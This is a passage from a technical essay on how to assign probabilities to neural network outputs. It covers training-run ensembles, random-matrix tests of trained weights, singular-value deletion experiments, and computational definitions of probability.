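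A better candidate might be a Bayesian posterior, which starts from the same random weights but gives more probability to networks that fit the training data. In the infinite-width limit, this posterior is a Gaussian process and is fairly easy to calculate. But Ariosto points out that this limit keeps the training set fixed while the layers grow without bound, whereas in modern networks a layer's width is usually comparable to the number of training examples. Ariosto's theory covers this case, giving an explicit formula for the error on new data in networks with one hidden layer and an approximate treatment of deeper ones.

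Even the right posterior would be of limited use if training didn't pick typical members of it. Scardecchia reviews a simple case where this happens, the binary perceptron, a single node whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose output is the sign of the weighted sum. Another perceptron of the same kind, the "teacher", labels the training examples. When there are fewer than about 1.245 examples per weight, exponentially many settings of the weights fit all of them. Physicists' calculations show that the typical solution is isolated, with no other solutions nearby. Yet the algorithms that succeed at this problem find solutions in dense clusters, which are a tiny minority and make fewer errors on new examples than the typical solution does. Averaging over all the solutions would therefore overestimate the error of the network the algorithm found. The calculations are not fully rigorous, but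 the mismatch with what the algorithms find is an empirical result. The conclusion is wrong here because the typicality premise is false, even if the concentration premise is sound.

Another possible ensemble is the set of repeated training runs with the same code, data and settings but different random seeds. A trained network is a draw from this ensemble as long as nobody chose the seed after seeing the results. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) takes this view and aims to estimate a model's expected performance over repeated runs. The main drawback is that each draw requires a complete training run. The study tries to get more precise estimates from a fixed number of runs by using the logs recorded during training. It checks its margins of error by resampling from 50 runs, which few developers could afford for a large language model.

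The spread between runs can be large. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, averaged 58% accuracy over 80 training runs on a small dataset, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The paper notes that runs can differ even with the seed fixed, because GPUs can add numbers in a varying order, as Cankaya also found in some inference routines.

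### Frequencies across training runs

Suppose an engineer trains 100 networks by the same procedure, and 70 of them output 1 on a certain input. The engineer could use 0.7 as the probability that the correct answer is 1, or as the probability that another network trained this way will output 1. These two uses of 0.7 need different justifications.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two training runs disagree with each other about as often as a single run is wrong. They traced this to calibration, meaning that of the inputs that a fraction q of runs assign to a class, about a fraction q belong to it. With two classes, two runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q), and a single run is wrong with the same probability, q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. One can therefore estimate a network's error rate without any correct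 answers, but only on data where the calibration holds.

*Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) used the same property to explain why test scores vary between runs. With two classes, m test inputs and an error rate of e, the variance of the score is about e/(2m). For an error rate of 5% on 10,000 inputs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan found that runs of standard image-recognition training made nearly independent errors, and that their true error rates varied much less than their test scores did. So the error rate in those experiments was close to self-averaging, even though the answers on individual inputs changed from run to run.

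If a new network comes from the same procedure as the other 100, then on the inputs where 70% of those runs output 1, it should also output 1 about 70% of the time, whether or not 1 is correct. This follows from the random draw alone, but only as an average over many new networks. A single network's fraction could be well above or below 70% if its departures from the majority tended to go in the same direction. Jordan's finding of nearly independent errors suggests that this is unlikely over a large set of inputs, because independent departures would mostly cancel out.

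Researchers also use the spread between runs as an error bar. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) trains a model of particle physics simulations several times with different seeds and takes the standard deviation of the results. The runs agreed closely when the training data included the case of interest and spread out visibly when it was left out. An error bar should behave this way, but this is only one example, and all the runs could still share the same mistake. A shared mistake would make the spread a bad guide to the truth about the particles, though it would not harm a forecast of what the next run will output.

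A network's internals seem to vary more between training runs than its error rate does. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a result by Nasermoghadasi (2026) on "features", patterns in a network's internal activity that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder. The strongest of 146 statistically significant features ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. The paper also cites an overlap of about 30% between features found with different seeds on identical data. Some of this variation may come from the autoencoder, which is itself a trained network. Even so, a researcher who studies one network and attributes a feature to the training method is assuming that the feature self-averages. The same paper reviews recent claims that reinforcement learning changes a model's internals and finds none supported by a comparison between the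 claimed change and the variation between runs.

### Who chooses the measure

"Almost every network" has no definite meaning without a measure, which defines how large one set of networks is relative to another. Critics of typicality arguments in statistical physics object that the conclusions depend mostly on the choice of measure. In the single ReLU node example, nearly every node has a mean output close to 0.56 if the weights have variance 2/n, but close to 0.40 if they have variance 1/n. For n = 256, each value is more than six standard deviations from what the other ensemble predicts, so nodes typical of one ensemble are very rare in the other.

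Physicists can justify their choice of measure fairly well for a gas. The laws of motion preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta, which makes volume a natural measure. Physicists can also argue, as Scardecchia does, for the distribution with the greatest entropy that fits the known constraints, because it assumes the least about everything else. Neither argument transfers easily to networks. Training doesn't preserve volume in the space of weights, since it pulls many starting points towards a few good regions. And the distribution with the greatest entropy depends on which quantities one uses to describe the network, such as its weights or the function it computes.

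A better reply for networks is that the measure is often on record. The training code specifies the distribution of the starting weights, including the variance of 2/n, and a pseudo-random number generator draws the weights from it, so the measure doesn't have to be chosen on philosophical grounds. Small errors in the measure may not matter much either. If each of the single node's weights were set to +√(2/n) or −√(2/n) by a coin flip, the mean output would still be 0.56, because it depends only on the length of the weight vector.

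This reply works for the ensemble of training runs as long as the record is complete and includes any later selection. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks whose accuracies vary as much as those of the 80 ResNet-50 runs, and releases the best one. By the author's calculation, its accuracy will typically be 5 or 6 percentage points above that of the average run. The correct ensemble then consists of networks that were each the best of 20 runs, but an outsider who downloads the weights may have no way of knowing about the selection.

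## Whether trained weights behave like random numbers

A trained network is not a typical draw from the distribution of its starting weights, but much of it might still be random. Training may change only some aspects of the starting weights, leaving a structured part that does the work and a remainder that does not. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, write a trained weight matrix as

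W = W₀ + W_noise

where W₀ contains what the network learned and W_noise is random. If this is right, an engineer could study W₀ closely and average over an ensemble for the rest.

Calling the remainder random could mean any of three things:

1. It passes statistical tests, because its measured statistics match those of independent random draws.
2. It is replaceable, meaning that someone could swap it for a fresh draw with the same statistics and the network would behave the same.
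3. It has no systematic effect on the output in question. For example, it makes the error rate neither higher nor lower than the average over fresh draws.

An engineer who wants to average over the remainder needs it to be replaceable, or at least to have no systematic effect. Statistical tests of randomness are easier to run than direct checks for these properties because they use only the weights, but passing them guarantees neither property. In the earlier example of a random two-layer network, the output weights v₁, …, vₙ are independent normal draws, so they pass these tests as often as any random numbers do. Yet replacing them with a fresh draw could change the share of inputs that give a positive output from 75% to 25%.

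Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, give an example of learned weights that look random. A "teacher" network with random weights labels the training data, and a "student" network of the same shape learns from those labels. A perfect student can end up with the teacher's own weights. These look entirely random, but replacing them with new random draws would erase everything the student learned.

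### The bits of a single weight

The simplest tests use only the weights' values, not their arrangement. One measures entropy, the average number of bits per weight that the best lossless compression would need if it coded each weight separately. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all values, where p is the probability of each value. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the remaining digits.

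By the author's calculation, independent normal draws in this format have only about 2.5 bits of entropy in the exponent, because most of them lie within a few powers of two of each other. The sign and the remaining digits have almost their full eight bits, which brings the total to about 10.5. A compression program could therefore save roughly a third of the space on weights that encode nothing, so compressibility is not evidence of learning.

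Incompressibility is not evidence that a weight's digits are unimportant. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix leaves the entropy of their digits unchanged, but it would ruin almost any trained network. Even a rounding error can change which token a model picks.

### Singular values and singular vectors

Tests from random matrix theory also take account of how the weights are arranged. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple terms,

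W = ν₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ν₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the layer's input that points along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value ν, and sends the result out along the direction u. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The layer strongly amplifies input along the v's with large singular values. If a singular value is set to zero, input along its v no longer affects the layer's output.

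Suppose the entries of an n × m matrix, with m no larger than n, are independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, nearly all of its singular values lie between ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m). Within that range, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution:

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πmσ²ν).

If the entries of a 512 × 512 matrix start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/512, a common choice, its singular values range from about 0 to 2 and their distribution is a quarter circle. A singular value well above 2 after training suggests that training added structure.

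A finer test looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which are rarely very small in a random matrix. If s is a gap divided by the average gap, its distribution is close to the "Wigner surmise",

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

The author calculates that 0.8% of gaps are then less than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for points scattered independently along a line.

The Porter–Thomas test checks whether a matrix's singular vectors look like those of a random matrix. In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector are approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a vector's entries with this distribution and gives a p-value. The p-value averages about 0.5 for random vectors and is close to 0 for a vector whose entries clearly don't fit the distribution.

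All these tests miss some kinds of structure. Singular values contain no information about directions, so replacing every u and v in a trained network with random ones would leave the scores on the first two tests unchanged, although the network would no longer work. The Porter–Thomas test ignores the order of a vector's entries, so a direction that picks out a useful pattern gets the same p-value as a scrambled version of it. The test also misses fairly large departures from the normal curve. With 512 entries, their cumulative distribution must differ from the normal one by about 6 percentage points somewhere before the test rejects randomness at the usual 5% level.

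### What the tests found in image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues tested image classifiers ranging from a network with three hidden layers of 512 nodes to the well-known AlexNet and VGG19. They could not reject the random prediction for the gaps between singular values in any layer they list. Most singular vectors also passed the Porter–Thomas test. The exceptions mainly belonged to the largest singular values, where the researchers think the networks stored what they had learned.

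The match with the Marchenko–Pastur law was looser. Trained matrices had some singular values above the random range, and the researchers fitted a modified curve to the rest. They took the curve's limits and variance from the data, which makes a good fit easier to get. Even so, the results are fairly strong evidence that most of the rest passes statistical tests for randomness.

Another experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt that the remainder is replaceable. The researchers trained the small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights change very little during learning. The second hidden layer then looked random on every test, including for the largest singular values. The network classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. When the researchers reset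 that one layer to its starting weights, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points to 42.3%, so training had changed the layer in a useful way even though it looked random.

The researchers could detect this learning by subtracting the starting weights from the final ones. The difference was a small matrix with a random-looking bulk, but the vectors for its largest singular values failed the Porter–Thomas test. Someone who downloads a finished network seldom has the starting weights, so they usually can't do this subtraction.

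### Deleting the part that looks random

In their 2022 paper on noise and information, Staats and colleagues tested how much small singular values matter by setting them to zero, smallest first, and measuring accuracy. In ordinary image classifiers, removing the small values had little effect on accuracy for either training images or new ones. In one network, training accuracy held up until they had removed about 90% of the singular values in a convolutional layer.

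The result was different when they trained the network on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising individual images. Training accuracy dropped sharply once they deleted more than 30% of the layer's singular values. The researchers conclude that networks store memorised labels mainly in intermediate singular values, even though the corresponding vectors pass the Porter–Thomas test. A fresh random draw with the same statistics would presumably not contain the memorised labels.

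The random-looking part of the weights can also make a network less accurate. For fully connected networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values, most of which looked random, raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5%. Whether the random-looking part matters also depends on which outputs one wants to predict. Anyone trying to predict a network's outputs on the mislabelled images it had memorised would have been wrong to delete that part.

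A deletion experiment is more informative when it includes a random change of the same size for comparison. If an output depends on only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, a change in a random direction typically moves the output about 1/64 as much as an equally long change along that direction. If deleting something does much more damage than a random change of equal length, the deleted part had a systematic effect. The same comparison applies to the error left when a sparse autoencoder approximates a network's internal activity, because the length of the error alone does not determine how much the output will change when the approximation replaces the real activity.

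### Random weights that other layers rely on

A network can depend on the particular values of its weights even when those weights are random. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained a network with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then deleted singular values making up 80% of the total from the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, but the accuracy of the one with frozen layers fell to chance.

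No statistical test could have found learning in the frozen layers, because there was none, but the later layers had adapted to the frozen layers' particular random weights. The experiment deleted weights instead of redrawing them at random, and deletion also weakens the signal passing through a layer. Redrawing them would probably do similar damage, since the later layers would receive inputs unlike any they had been trained on. This undermines the idea that weights left over from the random start can safely be averaged over.

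### Language models

*Small Singular Values Matter* mostly studies transformers: BERT, a 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia family, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their query matrices, which help determine which tokens a model draws on, have many singular values above the range predicted for a random matrix. The singular values of their attention-output matrices, which process the information drawn from those tokens, stay much closer to the random prediction.

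The researchers also compared the singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. In one BERT matrix, the overlap, which can be at most 1, exceeded 0.5 for vectors at both ends of the spectrum. By the author's calculation, a random vector's best match in BERT's 768-dimensional space would typically have an overlap of about 0.12. This is good evidence that the smallest singular values, as well as the largest, can reflect the data.

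To find out which parts Pythia needed, Staats and colleagues ranked each matrix's singular values and divided them into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from all matrices of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always splits its probability evenly among 20 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 20.

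Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projection matrices, which widen and then narrow the model's internal activity, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups in the middle. Their shape helps explain this. If a random matrix is four times as tall as it is wide, its singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n, so none start near zero. Training can lower one of them, which changes how much that direction counts relative to the others. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero, so a small one stands out less.

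The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that deleting singular values that deviate from the predictions for a random matrix raises perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk. The tests therefore help locate the most important structure, but they are much weaker evidence that everything else is replaceable. In Pythia's query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values also raised perplexity, though less than deleting larger ones did. The strongest evidence that the rest is replaceable comes from the attention-output matrices, where only a few singular values had much effect.

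Fine-tuning can change which singular values matter. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars from five random seeds, but deleting the same tenth after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. In the conference version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. They suggest that deleting small singular values might also undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow its developer's intentions, though this extrapolates from results on perplexity and question answering.

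Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text. A deletion that changed a model's answer to one request in a million would barely affect perplexity, so a very small rise does not rule out a systematic effect on rare failures.

### Redrawing the weights

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) tests whether random weights can replace trained ones if they keep each layer's covariance, which describes how the weights coming into a node tend to vary together. The procedure first draws new first-layer weights from a normal distribution with the trained layer's covariance. The new nodes respond to different patterns from the old ones, so the second layer's covariance no longer matches its inputs. To correct this, the procedure finds the rotation that best aligns the new network's activity with the trained network's, applies it to the second layer's covariance, and then draws the second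 layer. It repeats these steps through the network, then either redraws the final classifier in the same way or retrains it.

The paper concludes that in large enough networks, the covariances rather than individual nodes carry the relevant information. This is the best support so far for the claim that part of a trained network is replaceable. In smaller networks the covariances were not enough, and the results suggest that the trained weights were no longer normally distributed. The paper adds that more complex tasks may require wider networks for the method to work.

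The covariance that has to be kept can be large. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 nodes, a full covariance contains about 500,000 separate numbers, half as many as there are weights. The redraw also depends on aligning each layer with the one before, since there is no reason to expect layers drawn independently from their original covariances to work together.

As with Jordan's repeated training runs, networks with similar accuracy can give different answers. An engineer could therefore use such a redraw to estimate the error rate, but would need a closer comparison before using it to predict the output on a particular input.

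### When a few directions dominate

Even if most of a network can usefully be treated as random, a few directions in its weights can have a large effect on its error rate. Prakash and Martin (2026) argue this about networks trained for an unusually long time in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. In "grokking", a network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples for a long time before suddenly improving. Prakash and Martin kept training after this improvement until performance on new examples got worse again.

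Their test shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix, then compares the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix's covariance, which are proportional to the squares of its singular values, with the Marchenko–Pastur law. They call any outlier far above the range that law predicts for a random matrix a "correlation trap". Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so any outlier that remains must come from their values. By the author's calculation, a 200 × 200 matrix could have such an outlier if a single weight is more than about 14 times the standard deviation of the others, or if the average weight differs from zero by more than about 7% of that standard deviation.

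In a small transformer trained to do modular addition (addition on a clock face), average accuracy on new examples fell from 97% to 68% in the last phase of training, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Prakash and Martin found no outliers in any layer before the decline, but during it they found an average of about five per layer, out of more than 100 directions. They saw the same pattern in a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and in a GPT-2-style transformer.

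They argue that such outliers can stop the error on new examples from self-averaging. The variance of a quantity A is a sum over directions of fluctuation,

Var(A) = λ₁(b·v₁)² + λ₂(b·v₂)² + …

where λ is the amount of fluctuation along each direction v, and b describes how sensitive A is to changes. If 100 terms are about equal, each contributes 1% of the variance. If A is equally sensitive to all the directions but one λ is 1,000 times as large as each of the others, that direction contributes 91%. The fluctuations then no longer cancel as they do in a glass of water, even though 99 of the 100 directions look ordinary.

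The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that the outliers in the weights actually have this effect. An outlier matters only if the error is sensitive to its direction, as Prakash and Martin acknowledge. Their evidence is mainly that outliers appear as accuracy falls. A more direct test would compare how much the error varies among many networks with and without outliers. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual outliers with random vectors, some replacements hardly changed the outputs and others reduced accuracy further, which suggests that the networks were still using some of those directions.

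Prakash and Martin also found many outliers in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, but they treat these counts as screening evidence, not proof of harm. Martin wrote the software that counts the outliers, so replication by other researchers would be useful. The percentage of directions that look random is a poor measure of whether it is safe to average over a network's remainder, because the other directions may account for most of the variation in the output.

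## Probability as what a limited observer cannot improve on

The tests on trained weights check a short list of statistics, and a matrix can pass them all while storing something learned. Cryptographers use a stricter standard, treating a sequence as random if no test within a stated amount of computing can distinguish it from coin flips. The same standard helps make precise the idea that "probability 0.7" means a forecast that nobody with a limited computer could improve on.

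### Random to every test within a budget

A *test* is any program that reads a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 1 on 53% of the strings from a generator and on 50% of truly random strings, it has an *advantage* of 0.03. A generator is *computationally pseudorandom*, relative to a class of tests and a margin ε, if no test in the class has an advantage greater than ε.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string. The class of observers contains every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The margin by which any of them can tell the output from random bits must shrink faster than 1 over any fixed power of k. Equivalently, no polynomial-time program can predict the next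 bit noticeably better than a coin flip. Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe that there are.

This definition keeps the seed secret, because anyone who has it can recompute the whole string. A fully specified network comes with its seeds, so a closer comparison is a problem in which the public information determines the answer. Suppose someone picks x at random, applies a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and publishes the result y. Then y determines x and every yes-or-no fact about it. Yet for some of these facts, called hard-core predicates, no polynomial-time algorithm given y can guess the answer noticeably better than chance. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) uses them to construct problems where a constant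 forecast of 1/2 is the best that any polynomial-time algorithm can do.

### The parity of 100 bits

Parity gives a similar example without any unproved assumptions. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The observer's budget is the number of inputs they can read.

Flipping any bit the observer has not read would change the output without changing anything they saw. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the output is 1 exactly half the time, whatever the other 99 bits are. A forecast of q has an expected squared error of 1/4 + (q − 1/2)², which is smallest at q = 1/2. An observer who reads 99 bits therefore can't forecast the output any better than one who reads none, but an observer who reads all 100 can be certain of it.

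The probability that the output is 1 therefore depends on the observer's budget. It is 1/2 for an observer who can read 99 bits and either 0 or 1 for one who can read all 100, and neither is mistaken. The first observer has been given all 100 bits, so its uncertainty comes from unfinished computation rather than missing information about the world. The same is true of the 10% probability that Garrabrant and colleagues give to a remote digit of π being a 7.

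### A forecast for any function

Parity is a special case because it is easy to prove that 1/2 is the best forecast. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, prove that every function has a forecast that a given class of tests cannot fault. Let g be a function with values from 0 to 1, such as the output of a yes-or-no network. Fix a distribution of inputs, a margin ε and a class of tests, where each test f gives every input a number between −1 and 1. There is then a predictor h, which combines about 1/ε² of the tests, such that every f in the class satisfies

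|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε

where E is the average over inputs. In other words, no test in the class correlates with the predictor's errors by more than ε.

The proof builds h by repeated correction. Start with h = 0. If some test correlates with g − h by more than ε, add ε times that test to h (or subtract it if the correlation is negative), then look for another. Each correction changes the mean squared error, E[(g − h)²], by

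−2ε|E[f(g − h)]| + ε²E[f²].

The first term is below −2ε² and the second is at most ε², so each correction reduces the error by at least ε². The error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections. A slightly longer argument gives the same bound when h has to stay between 0 and 1.

The engineer in the earlier example always said 0.7. A hidden node was active on a fifth of the inputs, and the network output 1 on 20% of those inputs and 82.5% of the rest. Suppose the procedure starts from h = 0.7, with a margin of 0.05 and a single test, which is 1 if the node is active and 0 otherwise. The correlation is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.1, so the procedure lowers the forecast for active inputs in steps of 0.05. It stops at 0.45, where the correlation is −0.05, even though the true frequency for those inputs is 0.2.

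The forecast can stay this far off because the margin applies to the average over all inputs. In a group that makes up a share s of the inputs, the average error can be as large as ε/s. If s is less than ε, the theorem does not limit the error in that group, so a margin of 0.05 does not bound the error on failures that occur on one input in a million.

### What the theorem gives for a known network

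The number of tests in h depends only on ε, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more of them than a network with 100. The theorem splits the output into a predictable part, h, and a remainder, g − h, that no test in the class can distinguish from noise. This resembles the split of a weight matrix into W₀ and W_noise, but it is closer to what an engineer needs because the remainder is constructed to have almost no systematic effect that these tests can measure.

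For a modest list of tests, an engineer can find h in practice. By the author's calculation, 15,000 runs on random inputs are enough to estimate the correlations of a million tests to within 0.05, with 99% confidence. Finding h at that margin takes at most 400 corrections, and each could use new runs. Richer classes are harder to search. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to wire 100 logic gates, and each correction requires finding a wiring that correlates with the current errors. The theorem proves that h exists but gives no quick way to search so large a class.

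The predictor may also take a lot of computation to use. Trevisan and colleagues show that for any circuit size, there are functions for which every predictor of that size fails a somewhat larger test by a wide margin. So in general h can't be simpler than the tests it has to pass. If the observer has enough compute to run a forward pass, the class of tests includes the network itself and its opposite. To pass both, h must agree with the network to within 2ε on average, and the estimate no longer saves any computation.

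h also doesn't have to be informative. For parity and tests that read at most 99 bits, h = 1/2 passes perfectly. Trevisan and colleagues stress that their theorem covers even random functions, so h may be wrong about many inputs. A predictor that always gives the opposite of the parity also passes, because no test that skips a bit correlates with the parity. Trevisan and colleagues prove that no test in the class can have an average error below about half of h's. Parity shows that this bound can't be tightened, since the opposite predictor is always wrong and has an error of 1, while the best forecast that reads at most 99 bits has an error of 1/2.

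### Letting the tests see the forecasts

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets a standard that rules out such a predictor. It concerns forecasts about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Each forecast is used to simulate an outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 produces a 1 with probability 0.7. The forecasts pass if no test in the class can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones with an advantage greater than ε.

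The real outcomes can be completely determined, so the patient can be an input and survival can be the network's output. In one example, half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and the other half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. Forecasting 1/2 for every case is then the best feasible description, and the observer could not tell the real outcomes from coin flips.

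In the basic version, a test A sees only the input and an outcome. Its advantage works out as the size of

E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))(g(x) − h(x))]

which is the same kind of correlation as in the regularity theorem. The next version also shows the test each forecast. The predictor that always gives the opposite of the parity now fails immediately, because a test only has to compare forecasts with outcomes. Dwork and colleagues prove that this version is essentially equivalent to *multi-calibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups of inputs at once. The engineer who always said 0.7 fails it on the inputs that activate the hidden node. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) adds calibration to the regularity theorem itself, by setting the forecast to the true frequency among inputs that share the same value of a summary function.

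Two stricter versions let the tests query the predictor on other inputs or read its code. Both greatly increase the predictor size that Dwork and colleagues prove sufficient. For tests of size s, that size is about s/ε² if the tests receive only individual forecasts. If each test can make q queries, it is s times q raised to a power of about 1/ε². If the tests can read the code, it is doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε. Some of this increase looks unavoidable, because under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem on graphs, there are cases where every fast predictor fails a fast test with query access.

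A predictor that passes the tests can still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that one can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would find. For a fully specified network, a forecast of 1/2 may therefore pass every test the observer has the compute to run, even though the network's outputs follow an exact rule.

### The best forecast in polynomial time

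Kosoy judges forecasts by their squared error rather than by tests. In the motivating example, a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. About one number in 16 of that size is prime. This number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so the chance is multiplied by 2, 3/2 and 5/4. The result is about 22%, or about 24% without intermediate rounding. The bet is well worth taking at those odds, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

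The author calculates that someone who kept trying larger primes would have raised the estimate to just over 60% after 57 of them, then dropped it to zero at the 58th. Extra computation improves such forecasts on average, but here it made the forecast worse until the last step.

Kosoy's general definition starts with a sequence of probability distributions over questions, indexed by a size k. If f gives the true answers, a polynomial-time estimator P is optimal when every other polynomial-time estimator Q satisfies

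E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k)

where ε(k) becomes small as k grows. Under suitable conditions, these estimators behave much like probabilities. They are calibrated, the estimates for two incompatible claims add up, and there is a counterpart to conditional probability.

Kosoy proves that, for one particular choice of how ε(k) must shrink, an optimal estimator exists whenever an algorithm can efficiently generate random questions with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries every sufficiently short program on these examples, then uses the one with the smallest squared error. Some other problems have an optimal estimator only if it can use "advice", a string of bits worked out beforehand with no limit on computation.

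Running a network on random inputs produces examples of this kind, but polynomial time is more than enough to compute a single output. A forward pass takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the optimal polynomial-time estimator just runs the network and reports 0 or 1. An engineer could justify a forecast of 0.7 only under a tighter limit, such as a thousandth of the time for a forward pass. Kosoy's definition is more useful for questions about all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, which no polynomial-time method can try one by one. The distribution over questions then has to be a distribution over networks, so the engineer again has to choose an ensemble.

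### How much looks random

Finzi and colleagues measure how much of a set of data remains unpredictable to an observer with a time limit T. Among the programs that assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, they choose the program P with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, which they call *epiplexity*. It measures the structure the observer can learn. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the average number of further bits needed to record the data, which measures what still looks random. They prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits into n has almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer. The same output has only k bits of Shannon entropy, which ignores computing limits.

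They use these quantities mainly to compare training data, but they also define a version for predicting one variable from another, which suits predicting a network's outputs from its inputs. By the author's calculation, an engineer who always says 0.7 leaves 0.88 bits of entropy per output, and checking the hidden node reduces this to 0.68. If the check adds 1,000 bits to the program, it reduces the total of program length and entropy only when there are more than about 5,000 outputs. With fewer, the engineer should keep saying 0.7.

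### Forecasting one known input

These definitions all concern averages over a population of cases. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) makes this explicit by drawing each case from a population distribution before passing it to a test. If the population is a single known input, the idea of a best forecast within a budget is no longer useful. Either a program that prints 1 or a program that prints 0 is perfect and takes almost no time to run, but the engineer doesn't know which. For a similar reason, Kosoy's definition concerns only what happens as k grows, since anyone can write a finite number of answers into a program.

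The probability for a single input therefore depends on the larger population someone assigns it to. Suppose the input to the parity network is 100 zeros, which could have come from fair coin flips or from a source where each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 1. Before reading any bits, an observer would put the chance of an output of 1 at 50% for the coin flips and 9% for the other source. After reading 99 zeros, the observer would put it at 50% and 0.1%. The probabilities differ between the sources even though the network, input and budget are the same.

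Using the population the input came from, such as a company's user requests, removes some of this freedom. Good forecasts are also less sensitive to the choice of population than this example suggests. Kosoy proves that, under mild conditions, an optimal estimator stays optimal when an efficient program reweights the population, unless the inputs the program favours are too rare. A critic therefore can't beat the forecast by selecting a large, easily recognised group, such as the inputs that activate a certain node.

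But a single input is one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the population, too small for these guarantees to cover. An engineer can say only that no test they can feasibly run separates this input from a group in which the network outputs 1 for 70% of inputs. This is a better reason for betting at 0.7 than the network's overall frequency, because it takes account of every test the engineer can run. It is still a fact about the group, so the network could output 0 on this input even if all the forecasts were sound.

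### Does this make probability subjective?

Under this definition, a probability depends on the observer's computing time as well as their evidence, so both should be stated. Two engineers with different computers could give the same output different probabilities and both be right. This seems odd because the arithmetic already determines the output, but ordinary probabilities also depend on the observer, as they did for the bookie who had peeked at the coin.

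Kosoy proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ only slightly on average, so people who agree on the population, the budget and the way to score errors have little room to disagree about the probabilities. The scoring rule is needed because passing tests doesn't single out a forecast. For parity, a constant forecast of 1/2 and the true answer both pass every test that reads at most 99 bits, even when the tests are given the forecasts.

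A more serious difficulty is that an engineer can rarely show that a forecast is the best possible with the available computing power. Kosoy expects explicit optimal estimators to be hard to construct, because each one needs a proof that no other polynomial-time estimator does better. Computer scientists have very few proofs of that kind, and a developer might even have built the network to hide a pattern from tests that the engineer has the computing power to run. In practice, an engineer who gives a probability of 0.7 can report which tests failed to improve on it, but someone else with the same computer may still find one that does.

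## Probabilities learned from runs already made

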